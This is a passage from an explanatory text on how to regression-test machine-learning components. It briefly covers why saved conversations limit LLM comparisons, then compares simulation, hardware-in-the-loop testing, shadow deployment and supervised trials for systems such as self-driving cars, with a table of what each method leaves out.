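Saved conversations cause the same problem in LLM testing. The user's second message was a reply to the baseline's first message, so a candidate that asked a better opening question would have received a different reply. Testers can use saved conversations to check single answers, but to compare whole conversations, a person or a program playing the user has to talk to both versions.

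### Simulation, hardware in the loop and shadow deployment

With a simulator, engineers can run closed-loop tests without putting anyone at risk and repeat a rare event, such as a child running into the road, as often as they like with both versions. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence that the simulator represents the actual operating environment. In their example, a program that maps an area and locates a robot in it can perform very differently in the simulator Gazebo and on a physical robot, partly because simulators often neglect sensor noise such as reflections in laser measurements. Friction that changes with wear is also hard to simulate.

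Like artificial fog, a simulator is useful for regression testing if it ranks versions correctly. Engineers can check this by running several older versions through the same manoeuvres in the simulator and on a test track. If the simulator ranks a version above one that does better on the track, its result for the candidate is weak evidence.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real computer, and sometimes real sensors, to a simulated environment. It runs the deployed program, with its rounding, converted weights and delays, so it can reveal outputs that arrive too late. The scenery is still artificial, and if the simulator sends images straight to the computer, the test also leaves out the camera's lens and electronics.

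Shadow deployment runs the candidate in the actual system on live inputs while a stable version stays in control. Engineers can compare the two versions' outputs in real weather, with real dirt and a real mix of roads. But the test is open-loop again, because the candidate's outputs don't affect the car. If the candidate would have braked for a shadow, engineers can see the command in the log, but not whether the car behind would have stopped in time. The candidate also encounters only the situations that the stable version's driving leads to.

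| Method | Real parts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The component's software | Real sensors, wear, the deployed hardware |
| Hardware in the loop | The deployed computer, sometimes sensors | Real surroundings |
| Shadow deployment | The whole system and its surroundings | Effects of the candidate's own decisions |
| Supervised trial | The whole system, with the candidate's output in use | Dangerous events, and use without supervision |

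In a supervised trial, people use the candidate's output but can overrule it. Hawkins and colleagues give the examples of a lane-following system on a test track with experienced drivers, and a program for diagnosing eye disease that advises clinicians in a hospital for six months. Such a trial can reveal habits that users formed with the old version. But its results measure the program and its supervisors together, so they may overstate how well the product will perform if it later runs with less supervision.

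Shadow deployment and simulation work well together. The shadow run collects real situations in which the two versions disagree, so engineers don't have to guess them in advance. They can then rebuild those situations in the simulator, give the candidate control from that point on, and see which disagreements end in a collision and which make no difference.
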